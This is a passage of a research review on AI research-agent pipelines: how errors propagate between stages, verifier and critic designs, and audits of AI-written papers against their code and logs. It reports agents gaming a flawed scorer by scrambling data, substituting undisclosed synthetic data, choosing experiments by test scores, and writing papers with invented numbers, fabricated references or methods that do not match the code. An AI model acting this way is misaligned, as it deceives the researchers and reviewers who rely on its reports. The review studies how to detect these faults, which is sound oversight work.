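On this measure, the gate after the analyst did almost as well as the one before it. It may also have helped in a way that the count of new catches doesn't measure. The first gate flagged three quarters of the errors, yet most of the false numbers were still in the analyst's text. They became rare only in the writer's text, after another gate had flagged many of them again. Without gates, the share still present fell much less over the same step, from 92.2% to 65.9%. Repeating a correction that an agent has ignored may therefore be worthwhile. Singh and Pawar advise teams to prioritize the first gate, but they did not run the pipeline with that gate alone.

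The gates had the correct answers to compare with, which is the hardest condition to meet in research. A script can compare the learning-rate paper with its log, but it can't detect whether leaked test images inflated the logged figure. The rates may not carry over either, because they come from financial figures and from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were well behind the leading models of 2026. Newer agents may use corrections more reliably. Singh and Pawar also left out dollar errors smaller than 15%, which would be harder for a judge to notice.

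### How far an error travels

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the pipeline from three to seven stages. The stages are arithmetic calculations, each using the previous result, and a single Claude agent performs every stage in turn. The researchers planted one fault at the first stage and counted how many later stages came out wrong.

Faults such as a polluted context or conflicting outputs from other agents spread to an average of 0.93 later stages in the shortest chain and 4.67 in the longest, an increase of about 0.9 for each stage added. Tool failures did not spread, because the agent noticed them and did the calculation itself.

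The growth with pipeline length is almost automatic, because if every stage calculates with the number it receives, one wrong number makes all later results wrong unless an agent intervenes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their design. Agents did intervene when the fault was an ambiguous instruction, and guessed the intended operation in 30% of runs in the main test.

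The result for tool failures depends on how the task is worded. Chen and colleagues reworded the same calculation as a loan application that passes through an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. With this wording, the agent recovered from only 70% of tool failures, and the damage spread to an average of 0.6 later stages. A visible failure is easier to contain than a plausible wrong value, but the agent still has to notice it and know how to work around it.

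Retrying did not repair the hidden faults because the agent repeated its work with the same bad input. It recovered in 67% of cases when the researchers gave it a trusted value from the stage before the fault and allowed it to correct anything that looked wrong. With the same permission but no trusted value, it recovered in 8% of cases, about as often as with no help, so most of the benefit came from having something reliable to compare with.

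### Giving later stages the original problem

An alternative to adding gates is to let later stages access the first stage's input. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 math word problems in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They use "re-derivability" to mean the extent to which a stage can rebuild the information it needs from the original problem.

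Bu and colleagues' pipeline has four stages, which extract the quantities, set up the calculation, carry it out and format the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. They planted a bogus step followed by a wrong answer at the first stage, then gave the original problem to one, two or all three of the later stages. The table compares the extremes with a single request to the same model, using accuracies derived from their reported ratios.

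| Model | One request, no pipeline | Strict pipeline, no fault | Strict pipeline, with fault | All stages see the problem, no fault | All stages see the problem, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 20.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

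Giving the later stages the problem again roughly tripled accuracy after a fault. On the first three models, this did not fully undo the fault, because a confident wrong answer in the input still misled the later stages on some problems. On Llama, the strict pipeline did so badly without a fault that planting one made no detectable difference.

Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the stage directly after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, giving it to only that stage raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and added about 60 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to the roughly 900 already used. Giving it to the next stage as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and including the last stage brought no further gain. Bu and colleagues also replaced the words of the problem with blanks to check whether a longer prompt was enough to produce the benefit. It wasn't, and accuracy rose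 as they restored the words.

Even without a fault, the strict pipeline did worse than a single request on three of the four models, by 12.5 to 31.7 points. The apparent gain on the fourth, Phi-4, could be chance. A three-stage version roughly matched the single request but did not reliably beat it. Some of the benefit of supplying the original problem therefore comes from repairing damage caused by the handoffs. On Qwen3-14B, supplying it helped the fault-free pipeline by 30 points and the faulty one by 39, and the difference between these gains could be chance.

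This changes the case for putting a verifier at every stage. The compounding model assumes a fixed set of stages to check, but a team can sometimes remove a handoff and the loss that comes with it. A pipeline may still be necessary when a project needs different tools or runs longer than one agent can manage.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector agent to the faulty pipeline. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the original problem than when it could not. On the two Qwen models, an inspector that could not see the problem did not change the outcome on any item. On pipelines without a planted error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. Like this inspector, the reviewer in the Boeing example reasoned well but had nothing to check the figures against.

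When every stage already saw the problem, also passing on the full history of earlier outputs made no detectable difference on three models and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on Llama. If the first stage is wrong, the history contains its error too. A writer agent needs the filings or logs themselves, since a longer transcript of other agents' conclusions may only repeat the mistake.

The models were small and had extended reasoning turned off, and the researchers planted only one kind of fault. They disclose that they settled their statistical plan after seeing the main results, but the effects are too large for the choice of test to matter much. The findings are harder to apply to research because an inspector shown a whole word problem may simply solve it again in seconds, whereas no agent can rebuild a training run from the research question. This is a bigger limitation than the others.

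The source that later stages receive determines what they can rebuild. In the learning-rate project, a stage that received all twenty result files could detect that the 77% was selectively reported, and one that received the data script could detect the leaked test images. A stage that received only the research question could detect neither problem. Singh and Pawar mention a related option, handoffs that carry citations or labelled data fields instead of free text, but did not test it. An experiment could compare gates and sources directly by planting errors at every stage of one pipeline and running it with gates only, with sources only, and with both.

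### Where upstream errors did little damage

Errors that arise naturally in a pipeline don't always cause errors in later steps. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used a chain of language models to prepare 3,900 machine-learning papers and their reviews for testing AI reviewers. The models split each review into separate opinions, sorted them into categories and grouped those on the same topic. When a reviewer disagreed with an author or a second reviewer, another model used the meta-review, the conference's summary of the discussion, to decide who was right. Human annotators checked the results for 50 papers.

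For disputes between reviewers and authors, the final judgement was wrong 31.4% of the time when the category assigned earlier was right and 47.5% of the time when it was wrong (weighted by text length). Most categories were right, so only 15.7% of the final errors followed a wrong category. Many of those judgements would have been wrong anyway. If every category had been right and the error rate had been 31.4% throughout, total errors would have fallen by only about 5%.

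For disputes between reviewers, the share was 3.2%, but only two items had an upstream fault, too few to support a conclusion. Ambiguous comments may also be hard both to sort and to judge, so cascading errors may not explain all of the difference between 31.4% and 47.5%. Deng and colleagues found that errors clustered in difficult papers. Every judgement was right in 48% of papers, and every judgement was wrong in 18%.

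The chain's layout probably helps explain the result. The model that settles a dispute receives the reviewer's comment, the author's reply and the meta-review, so a wrong category removes little of the information it needs. The Boeing analyst had only the false number. In a chain like Deng and colleagues', a better judge at the end would help much more than a gate after the sorting step.

### Real errors in automated meta-analysis

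The study closest to real research here concerns meta-analysis, the statistical part of a systematic review. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, built a system for this and compared it with others, including Lin and Yeh's meta-pipe. They traced some errors that the systems made on their own, but planted none.

In one case, the task was to extract deaths within 90 days for a review of trials in which doctors removed blood clots after large strokes. For the SELECT2 trial, OpenHands CLI, a general-purpose agent, extracted in-hospital deaths instead. It reported 42 deaths among 178 treated patients and 44 among 174 controls. The correct figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171.

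Both pairs of numbers appear in the source, so checking that they do would not catch the error. The error also leaves the comparison almost unchanged, with about 7% fewer deaths under treatment in either case, so someone who checked only whether the estimated effect looked reasonable would be unlikely to notice it. But it makes the death rate among treated patients look like 24% when it was 38%.

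In another trial from the same review, meta-pipe recorded that 58 treated patients had died or were severely disabled after 90 days, but the correct number was 36. The wrong count went into the statistical calculations and then into the manuscript. The conventional statistics program in Lin and Yeh's pipeline could not detect the error.

Xie and colleagues try to prevent such mix-ups by labelling every result with its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis, and requiring later stages to keep the label. At extraction, a gate also rejects any result containing a number that the system can't link to a place in the source. Their percentages imply that this gate removed ten complete results, six of them wrong and four right, and let 29 wrong ones through. A count of in-hospital deaths could still pass, because it has a real source. Telling the model exactly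 which result to look for seems to have helped more than the gate. Without those instructions, the F1 score for extraction fell from 86.3% to 81.6%.

Xie and colleagues also ran four systems on seven reviews, from data extraction to the finished manuscript. MetaRigor got 72.2% of 2,133 reference facts right, and the next best, Codex CLI, got 61.4%. In a separate test where both extracted results from identical inputs, MetaRigor led by much less, 87.2% to 84.6%. The wider gap in the full run is consistent with the labels stopping errors from carrying over, but it could also come from judging the quality of the evidence and writing the manuscript, which MetaRigor did better even with correct inputs. The comparison therefore can't separate inherited errors from new ones. An experiment could separate them by planting the in-hospital deaths in each system's extraction file and checking which manuscripts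 still reported them as 90-day deaths.

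## Research systems with built-in verifiers, as their builders report them

Several teams now design research systems around their checks instead of adding a reviewer at the end. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system designed to meet a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every citation, number, method description and conclusion in a paper to be traceable to recorded evidence. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a Google blog post, presents the same system under that name and calls it an experimental prototype.

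### From the literature to a draft

ScientistOne's first stage collects the literature. It starts from two to four papers and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to find 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model scores each one for relevance, and the run stops if fewer than five are relevant enough. Other agents read about 100 papers in full and write a brief with the best known results, the baselines and an experiment plan. A critic sends the brief back for revision up to five times.

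The second stage searches for a solution. A model proposes approaches and scores them for novelty and feasibility. The best proposals go to five parallel branches, where a coding agent submits up to four versions of its program to a scoring program. The system keeps the two best branches, starts new ones from them, and repeats this for five rounds. It then discards solutions that appear to break the task's rules, picks the highest-scoring remaining solution, and runs ablations on it.

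In the third stage, a model first writes an outline of the argument instead of a paper. Each factual claim in the outline has a tag that points to a log line, a score file, a reference or an ablation result. Three steps then repeat:

- Ground applies fixed rules. The reported score must match the score of the selected run, every tagged file must exist, and each baseline must lead back to the brief or carry a label that marks it as an estimate.
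- Critic is a single model call that looks for contradictions, overclaims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
- Resolve is another model call, which rewrites the outline to deal with both sets of objections. It drops or softens claims that lack support.

The loop runs at most twice, and ends early if no objections remain or their number stops falling. The outline can therefore still have known faults when the loop ends, but the system abandons the run if too few claims have support. If the run continues, a model then writes the paper one section at a time.

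### A number, a citation and a method

Turning the outline into prose can introduce new errors, so a Claim Verifier checks the draft. Suppose the learning-rate project went through ScientistOne and the draft says the new schedule reaches 77% accuracy. The sentence carries a tag with a line number in the experiment log. The verifier extracts the 77% figure and looks for a match within three lines of the tagged one, converting units where needed and allowing a difference of up to 5%. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in a description of a GPU, and Meng and colleagues found at most two to four real mismatches.

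This check confirms that a number came from the log but doesn't test whether it means what the paper claims. If 77% is the best of twenty runs, it passes because it is in the log. The tolerance is also loose for small effects. If the log gives 76.1%, the verifier would accept a reported 79%, turning a 0.1-point gain over the 76% baseline into a 3-point gain. The Ground step should catch this in the headline score, but secondary figures get only the looser check.

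Suppose the draft cites an earlier paper for the claim that constant learning rates reduce accuracy. The verifier looks up the reference in the bibliography, gives a language model the cited paper's abstract and asks whether it supports the claim. The reference is very unlikely to be invented, because every bibliography entry came from the database, and the team's own audit found no invented references among 337. It is harder to establish whether the paper supports the claim, because the abstract may not mention the finding. Meng and colleagues do not report how often the model judges support correctly.

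Finally, suppose the draft says the schedule advances once per pass through the data. The verifier compares this wording with the tagged part of the experiment log and accepts the claim if the two texts overlap enough, without reading the code. An agent that introduced the bug in the schedule would probably have logged the schedule it intended, so the false description would pass.

One of ScientistOne's own papers contains a similar error. It describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the submitted code is a deterministic routing procedure that never calls a language model. The error may have arisen because ScientistOne had used language models to search for the solution, so its log may well have described such a search. Meng and Pfister's post gives the same phrase as an example of rival systems' errors but does not mention this paper.

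Meng and colleagues credit a "method-code cross-check" in the verifier with catching nearly all such cases, but the rule they describe compares the draft only with the log. In their audit, the other 14 papers did match their code. Another likely reason for this is that the model that writes the outline receives the code. That fits Bu and colleagues' finding that later stages do better when they have access to the original source.

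When a check fails, a model rewrites the sentence to match its source, or removes the claim if nothing supports it. The system automatically drops claims that the writer marked as unsourced. Meng and Pfister instead write in their post that such claims are restated conservatively "rather than removed". Restating avoids leaving gaps in the paper, but a model must judge how much to weaken the claim. A draft becomes the final paper only when no blocking violations remain.

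The verifier has no rule for conclusions, which Meng and colleagues list as an open problem. They attribute some of the system's weak papers to this kind of gap. An AI reviewer scored three runs on one task 1, 3 and 8 out of 10, and the rejected runs contained claims that the verifier did not fully catch, such as calling a result "near-optimal".

### Three other designs

*SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one critic agent, which runs after the data analysis and again after the experiments. It assesses accuracy, completeness and neutrality (freedom from bias). For each, it gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and a repair instruction, and it returns an overall verdict of pass or revise. The separate instructions are meant to let agents fix one part of the work without repeating the rest.

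The verdict then goes to an approval step, where a human expert can review it or, in unattended runs, another agent compares the critic's claims with the project files. This is a sensible defence against false alarms. By default the loop ends after two retries, even if the critic still has objections, so that the pipeline does not stall. The work can then apparently continue, so the critic cannot always block it.

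*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents PTAH, a system that searches the web and writes illustrated reports but runs no experiments. Its verifier works at three stages. During planning, rules check format and tool use, and a model judges whether the plan covers the question. During research, the verifier checks that sources support the claims, that numbers and references agree, and that images suit their sections, and it returns failed packages to the researcher agent. During writing, further passes revise each section; keep, edit or delete each image; and tidy the finished web page. The planner, researcher and verifier all run on Qwen3-32B, so they may miss the same errors.

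*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work most finely, into 23 stages that run from setting the topic to verifying citations. An earlier version had 12 stages, but each gave the model too many jobs at once, and the poor results compounded. Versions with more than 30 stages spent too much effort rebuilding context at every handoff.

Each of the 23 stages has a formal contract that lists the required inputs and outputs, their types, the conditions for acceptance and error codes. The contract for hypotheses, for example, can require at least two to be marked falsifiable. A program can enforce this, but it checks only for the mark. Three agents debate whether an experiment could really refute the hypothesis. One proposes bold ideas, one judges feasibility and one looks for weaknesses. A second panel of three debates the results before any writing starts.

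AutoResearchClaw also stores every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. A program then compares the numbers in the finished draft with the registry. It blocks the paper if it finds an unmatched number in the abstract, experiments or results, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder. The system checks references against four databases in turn, and a model then judges their relevance.

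| System | Stage | What it checks | Rule or model | Correctness or contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | Idea | Novelty and feasibility | Model | Mostly contribution |
| ScientistOne | Code and runs | Task score, and breaches of the task's rules | Program for the score, model for breaches | Correctness |
| ScientistOne | Writing | Numbers, citations, methods and overclaims | Rules for numbers and methods, model for the rest | Correctness |
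| SciDER | Idea | Novelty, feasibility, impact and specificity | Model | Mostly contribution |
| SciDER | Data analysis | Accuracy, completeness and neutrality | Model | Correctness |
| SciDER | Code and runs | Syntax, types and style, then the same three qualities | Rules, then model | Correctness |
| PTAH | Planning | Format and tool use, then coverage of the question | Rules, then model | Correctness |
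| PTAH | Research | Support for claims, consistency of numbers, relevance of images | Mostly model | Correctness |
| PTAH | Writing | Evidence, citations, images and layout | Mostly model | Correctness and presentation |
| AutoResearchClaw | Idea | Required fields, then novelty, feasibility and weaknesses | Rules, then model | Both |
| AutoResearchClaw | Code and runs | Syntax, forbidden operations, hard-coded results, identical ablations | Rules | Correctness |
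| AutoResearchClaw | Analysis | Significance, data leakage and reproducibility | Model | Correctness |
| AutoResearchClaw | Writing | Numbers against the registry, references against databases | Rules, with a model for relevance | Correctness |
| AutoResearchClaw | Review | Soundness, novelty, presentation and significance | Model | Both |

Every check of contribution in the table is a model's opinion, and none of the four systems has a rule that compares the described method with the code. A registry of numbers cannot prevent a paper from misdescribing its code. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent receives no information about how the program works, and in Meng and colleagues' audit, only 3 of the system's 15 papers described their code faithfully.

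### What changed when builders removed a check

The ScientistOne and SciDER papers report no ablation that removes a verifier or critic. Meng and colleagues varied only the size of the search. Lin and colleagues removed the data analysis and compared ideas before and after their search for better ones. They still credit cycles of criticism and revision for the system's results on coding benchmarks, although in several cases the rival systems also ran on different models. The other two teams did test their systems with checks removed.

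| System | Component removed | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTAH | Verifier | Accurate citations, as a share of all | 87.5% | 30.3% |
| PTAH | Verifier | Accurate citations per report | 9.64 | 4.75 |
| PTAH | Refinement after the first draft | DeepResearch Bench score | 45.16 | 42.13 |
| PTAH | Refinement after the first draft | Image quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 2.77 |
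| PTAH | Refinement after the first draft | Presentation quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.49 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Both debates | Paper quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Both debates | Papers accepted | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Verification of results | Paper quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.62 | 5.48 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Verification of results | Papers accepted | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
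| AutoResearchClaw | Debates and automatic repair of failed runs | Paper quality, from 1 to 10 | 5.62 | 3.47 |
| AutoResearchClaw | Debates and automatic repair of failed runs | Papers accepted | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 completed |

PTAH's verifier made the largest difference. Without it, 14 of 100 tasks failed at planning because of unreadable output, repetition or wrong tool calls, and another 18 failed during research. The citation figures for this run therefore cover only the 68 completed reports. Much of the verifier's value came from catching malformed work that would have stopped the next stage, which is simpler than judging evidence.

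PTAH also ran more searches with the verifier, 12.8 per task compared with 5.1 without it, because failed checks sent agents back for more evidence. An ablation with the same number of searches in both versions would show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

WebThinker, a single agent that uses the same base model as PTAH, had a citation accuracy of 60.7% with 5.9 searches per task. PTAH without its verifier had half that accuracy with nearly as many searches. Some of the verifier's benefit may therefore come from repairing damage that handoffs in the pipeline caused, as in Bu and colleagues' experiments. However, WebThinker produced only 2.3 accurate citations per report, fewer than PTAH did even without its verifier.

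In AutoResearchClaw, removing the debates reduced quality by 1.37 points, the largest drop from any single component. Liu and colleagues removed both panels at once, so the result does not show whether criticism helped more before or after the experiment. They also ran each version three times per topic and kept the highest-scoring paper. In single runs on the same ten topics, the full system averaged 4.03 over eight valid papers, compared with 5.62 for the best of three. Selecting the best of three runs may therefore have raised scores about as much as the debates did.

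The verification result is more informative because a person audited the papers. Without the check, acceptances rose from three to five, but three of those five papers contained values that no experiment had produced. That left two accepted papers without invented numbers, compared with three for the full system, a difference that could easily be chance. Average quality barely changed, so the model judge's scores hardly reflected the fabrication. Tuning the pipeline to maximize this judge's acceptances would have favored removing the verifier.

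Liu and colleagues also conclude that the mechanisms reinforce each other, so that removing two does more harm than the separate losses combined. Their results support this for paper completion but not for quality. Removing the debates lowered quality by 1.37 points, and removing automatic repair lowered it by 0.79. Removing both lowered it by 2.15 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses (2.16).

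A number can pass AutoResearchClaw's registry check even if the experiment behind it is meaningless. In one run, the system compared eight cross-validation methods, and all eight gave a bias of exactly zero. The registry accepted these values because they were real measurements. The coding agent's instructions call for a pilot run that warns if every condition scores the same, but this evidently did not prevent the failure. In a second run with human guidance, someone asked the system to check that the methods produced different outcomes, and the final paper reported real differences between them.

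Liu and colleagues tested human guidance more widely, and their results are evidence against checking every stage. Papers scored an average of 7.27 when people intervened at six chosen points, but 5.19 when they had to approve every stage. The average was 4.28 with guidance only before the experiment and 5.08 with guidance only from the analysis onward. The team argues that early advice makes the experiment feasible and late advice keeps the claims in line with the evidence, while routine approvals only add noise. This explanation is plausible, but each setting had one run per topic and between six and ten valid papers.

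### Builders' own measures

Model judges produced most of these scores, often on tests that the builders had designed. For example, Liu and colleagues wrote the benchmark on which their system, AutoResearchClaw, beat the second version of the AI Scientist by 54.7%. AutoResearchClaw also had human help in that comparison, while its rival had none. Without that help, it led by 42%.

Zhang and colleagues designed PTAH's image and presentation scores, and replaced the judges in existing benchmarks with a larger model from the Qwen family, which PTAH also uses. Four people compared reports on 25 tasks, and their preferences broadly agreed with the image and presentation scores. These four people did not check the citations, where the most important effect in the ablation appeared.

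ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer built by some of the same Google researchers, gave ScientistOne's papers an average score of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for the best rival system. ScholarPeer ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that all the systems used to write their papers. Meng and colleagues attribute ScientistOne's lead to the Claim Verifier, but the systems differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that ScholarPeer is no substitute for human experts and that their own audit does not measure novelty or significance.

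SciDER reports results on outside benchmarks and from a questionnaire in which 13 experts rated its helpfulness 4.85 out of 5. Its novelty score measures how far an idea is from existing papers, weighted by their citations. An idea can score high because it is original or because nobody thought it worth pursuing.

### When a program judges the result

A research system can avoid most of these problems if a program can measure success directly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring program. Language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores each version, and later proposals build on the better ones. Novikov and colleagues removed several components in ablations, but not the scoring program, since the search needs scores to choose between versions.

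One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard comparison, Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice, needs 49. Anyone can expand the formulas and confirm that they give the right product with that many multiplications, regardless of how the model found them. The check does not show that the method is faster on a real computer, where additions and moving data also take time. It also does not show that saving one multiplication matters, which people had already judged when they chose the problem.

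Choosing a well-known record as the target also makes part of the contribution check a numerical comparison, because any result that beats the record is new. This works only if the record is up to date and the score measures the right thing. Ganesan's system cited an outdated record in one run and reversed its score in another.

ScientistOne's coding agent exploited a flawed scoring program more often when it could submit more versions per attempt. The task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work when reading successive rows. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in their own columns, so a solution could score higher by scrambling the data. Almost no attempts gamed the score with four versions, about half did with eight, and about 70% did with twenty. These figures come from single runs, but they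 fit the prediction that more selection favours solutions that exploit gaps in the score.

Adding parallel branches with only four versions per attempt produced fewer violations, presumably because each attempt had less time to refine a trick. ScientistOne also has a filter for rule-breaking solutions, but one of its submitted programs still scrambled columns. When the team audited the program, only one of five model judges detected this.

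A proof checker is much harder to exploit. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean (OpenAI, 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Readers can rely on Lean's guarantee for those proofs instead of following them themselves. The other manuscripts have no such guarantee, and OpenAI reportedly warned that they could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

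The reader still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. For example, Goldbach's unsolved conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. The proof would be valid but would leave the actual conjecture unsolved. Mistakes in real formalisations can be far less obvious, especially when a model writes both the definitions and the proof.

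Lean also does not separate important theorems from trivial ones. Specialists sorting the 722 manuscripts can skip many of the proofs, but they still have to read the statements and decide which theorems matter.

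## Audits of AI-written papers against their code and logs

Few AI-written papers come with a proof that a program can check, so reviewers mostly judge them by reading. An audit compares a finished paper's claims with its code and logs. The paper from the learning-rate project reports a plausible gain from 76% to 77%, but an auditor with the log would also see the nineteen runs it leaves out.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an early outside test of the first AI Scientist, found irrelevant citations and unfinished sections that any reader would notice. But four of the seven manuscripts also contained wrong or invented numbers, which are much harder to spot by reading the paper alone.

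Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. In *MLReplicate* (2026), three of them judged 37 papers from several research systems and found ten good enough to accept. Human experts were much more critical. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites the BadScientist experiment, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under some forms of attack.

### Four tests for misconduct

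Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory (developed by the chip company AMD with Johns Hopkins University) for four kinds of bad practice. They invented a task so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. A program has to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

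In the first test, each system had to choose four benchmarks from 20 datasets that ranged from easy to hard. The datasets were listed in random order under random names. The best earlier score on each, when shown, was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores. The easiest of five tiers then made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when the scores were hidden. It may have chosen these datasets because they were easy, or because it took a high earlier score as a sign of a good dataset.

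The second test checked for data leakage. Machine-learning researchers fit a model on a training set, compare versions on a validation set and keep a test set for the final measurement. Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a program that applied the correct rule every time could score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the agent had used the test labels.

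Neither system did so in any of its 20 runs. But the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.48% in another. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither. In one of them it reported 66%, which looked plausible because the ceiling was 70%, and the substitution was visible only in the code and logs.

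For the third test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They mislabelled particular test sequences to make one measure or the other look worse, then checked whether a system reported only the better one. Neither system selected measures this way. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better result. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but often replaced them with measures it had not been asked to use.

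The fourth test examined the internal scorer that each of the two systems uses to pick the most promising of its own experiments. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that training, validation and test results all ranked the five in the same order. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result, and had the scorer choose again.

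| Experiment that the scorer chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores should not influence which experiment is chosen, because picking the one that happens to do best on the test set inflates the reported result. Both scorers used test scores, and the AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. This is the clearest of the four findings, but the fault is in the software's design, which let the scorer see the test results. A person who saw the reversed scores might also hesitate to pick an experiment that had done badly on the test set.

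The remedy is to hide the test results until the choice is final. Sakana AI's next system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), partly supports this. It can use one scoring program during the search and another at the end, though the second is optional. When agents set up the task, a model checks that the two programs use separate data.

### The developers' reply

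Shah has described the results more strongly in public than the paper does. He told a research integrity conference that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report from the journal *Science*. The paper documents undisclosed synthetic data, but it reports no evidence that the agents deliberately misused metrics and does not establish why they replaced the data.

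Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously". He added that such systems come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on the AI Scientist, said his team does not advocate publishing the output as it stands. Sakana AI did not respond to questions from Undark for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

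Neither developer disputes the results. Both respond that a human is responsible for catching these faults, which is reasonable only if that person looks at more than the paper.

### How much the logs and code helped

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults when auditing projects. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, for example, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set and edited the logs to match. The model judged projects from the paper alone, or from the paper with its logs and code.

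| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

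Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone barely helped the auditor. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* quotes newer figures from Luo and colleagues that show the same pattern, with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when the logs and code were added. This is the most direct evidence that process checks catch faults in research that a reading of the outcome misses. It doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the auditor received both together. The planted leakage may also have been easier to find than natural leakage, since the researchers left evidence of it in both the logs and the code.

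If one paper in ten had a fault, a false-alarm rate of 30% would mean that fewer than one in four flagged papers was faulty. Such an auditor could help people decide which papers to inspect, but it shouldn't reject papers by itself. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research, which would make that inspection possible.

### Five systems and four checks

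Meng and colleagues, who built ScientistOne, audited its papers together with those of four other systems. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing tasks, such as finding cheap routes for data between cloud servers. The audit had four checks:

- Scores: re-run the submitted program and compare its score with the one in the paper. This covered 12 papers per system, because the score on one task depends on the hardware.
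- Rules: have five model judges read the code for breaches of the task's rules, and decide by majority.
- References: look up every entry in the bibliography in scholarly databases.
- Methods: have model judges compare the method section with the code. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counts as a mismatch.

| System | Scores confirmed | Papers with rule breaches | Invented references | Methods that match the code |
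|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Scores went unconfirmed for different reasons. In four of the AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the writing model had taken a score from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation, for a program that scored 22.79. By contrast, some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing when the auditors ran them, so their results couldn't be confirmed but weren't shown to be false.

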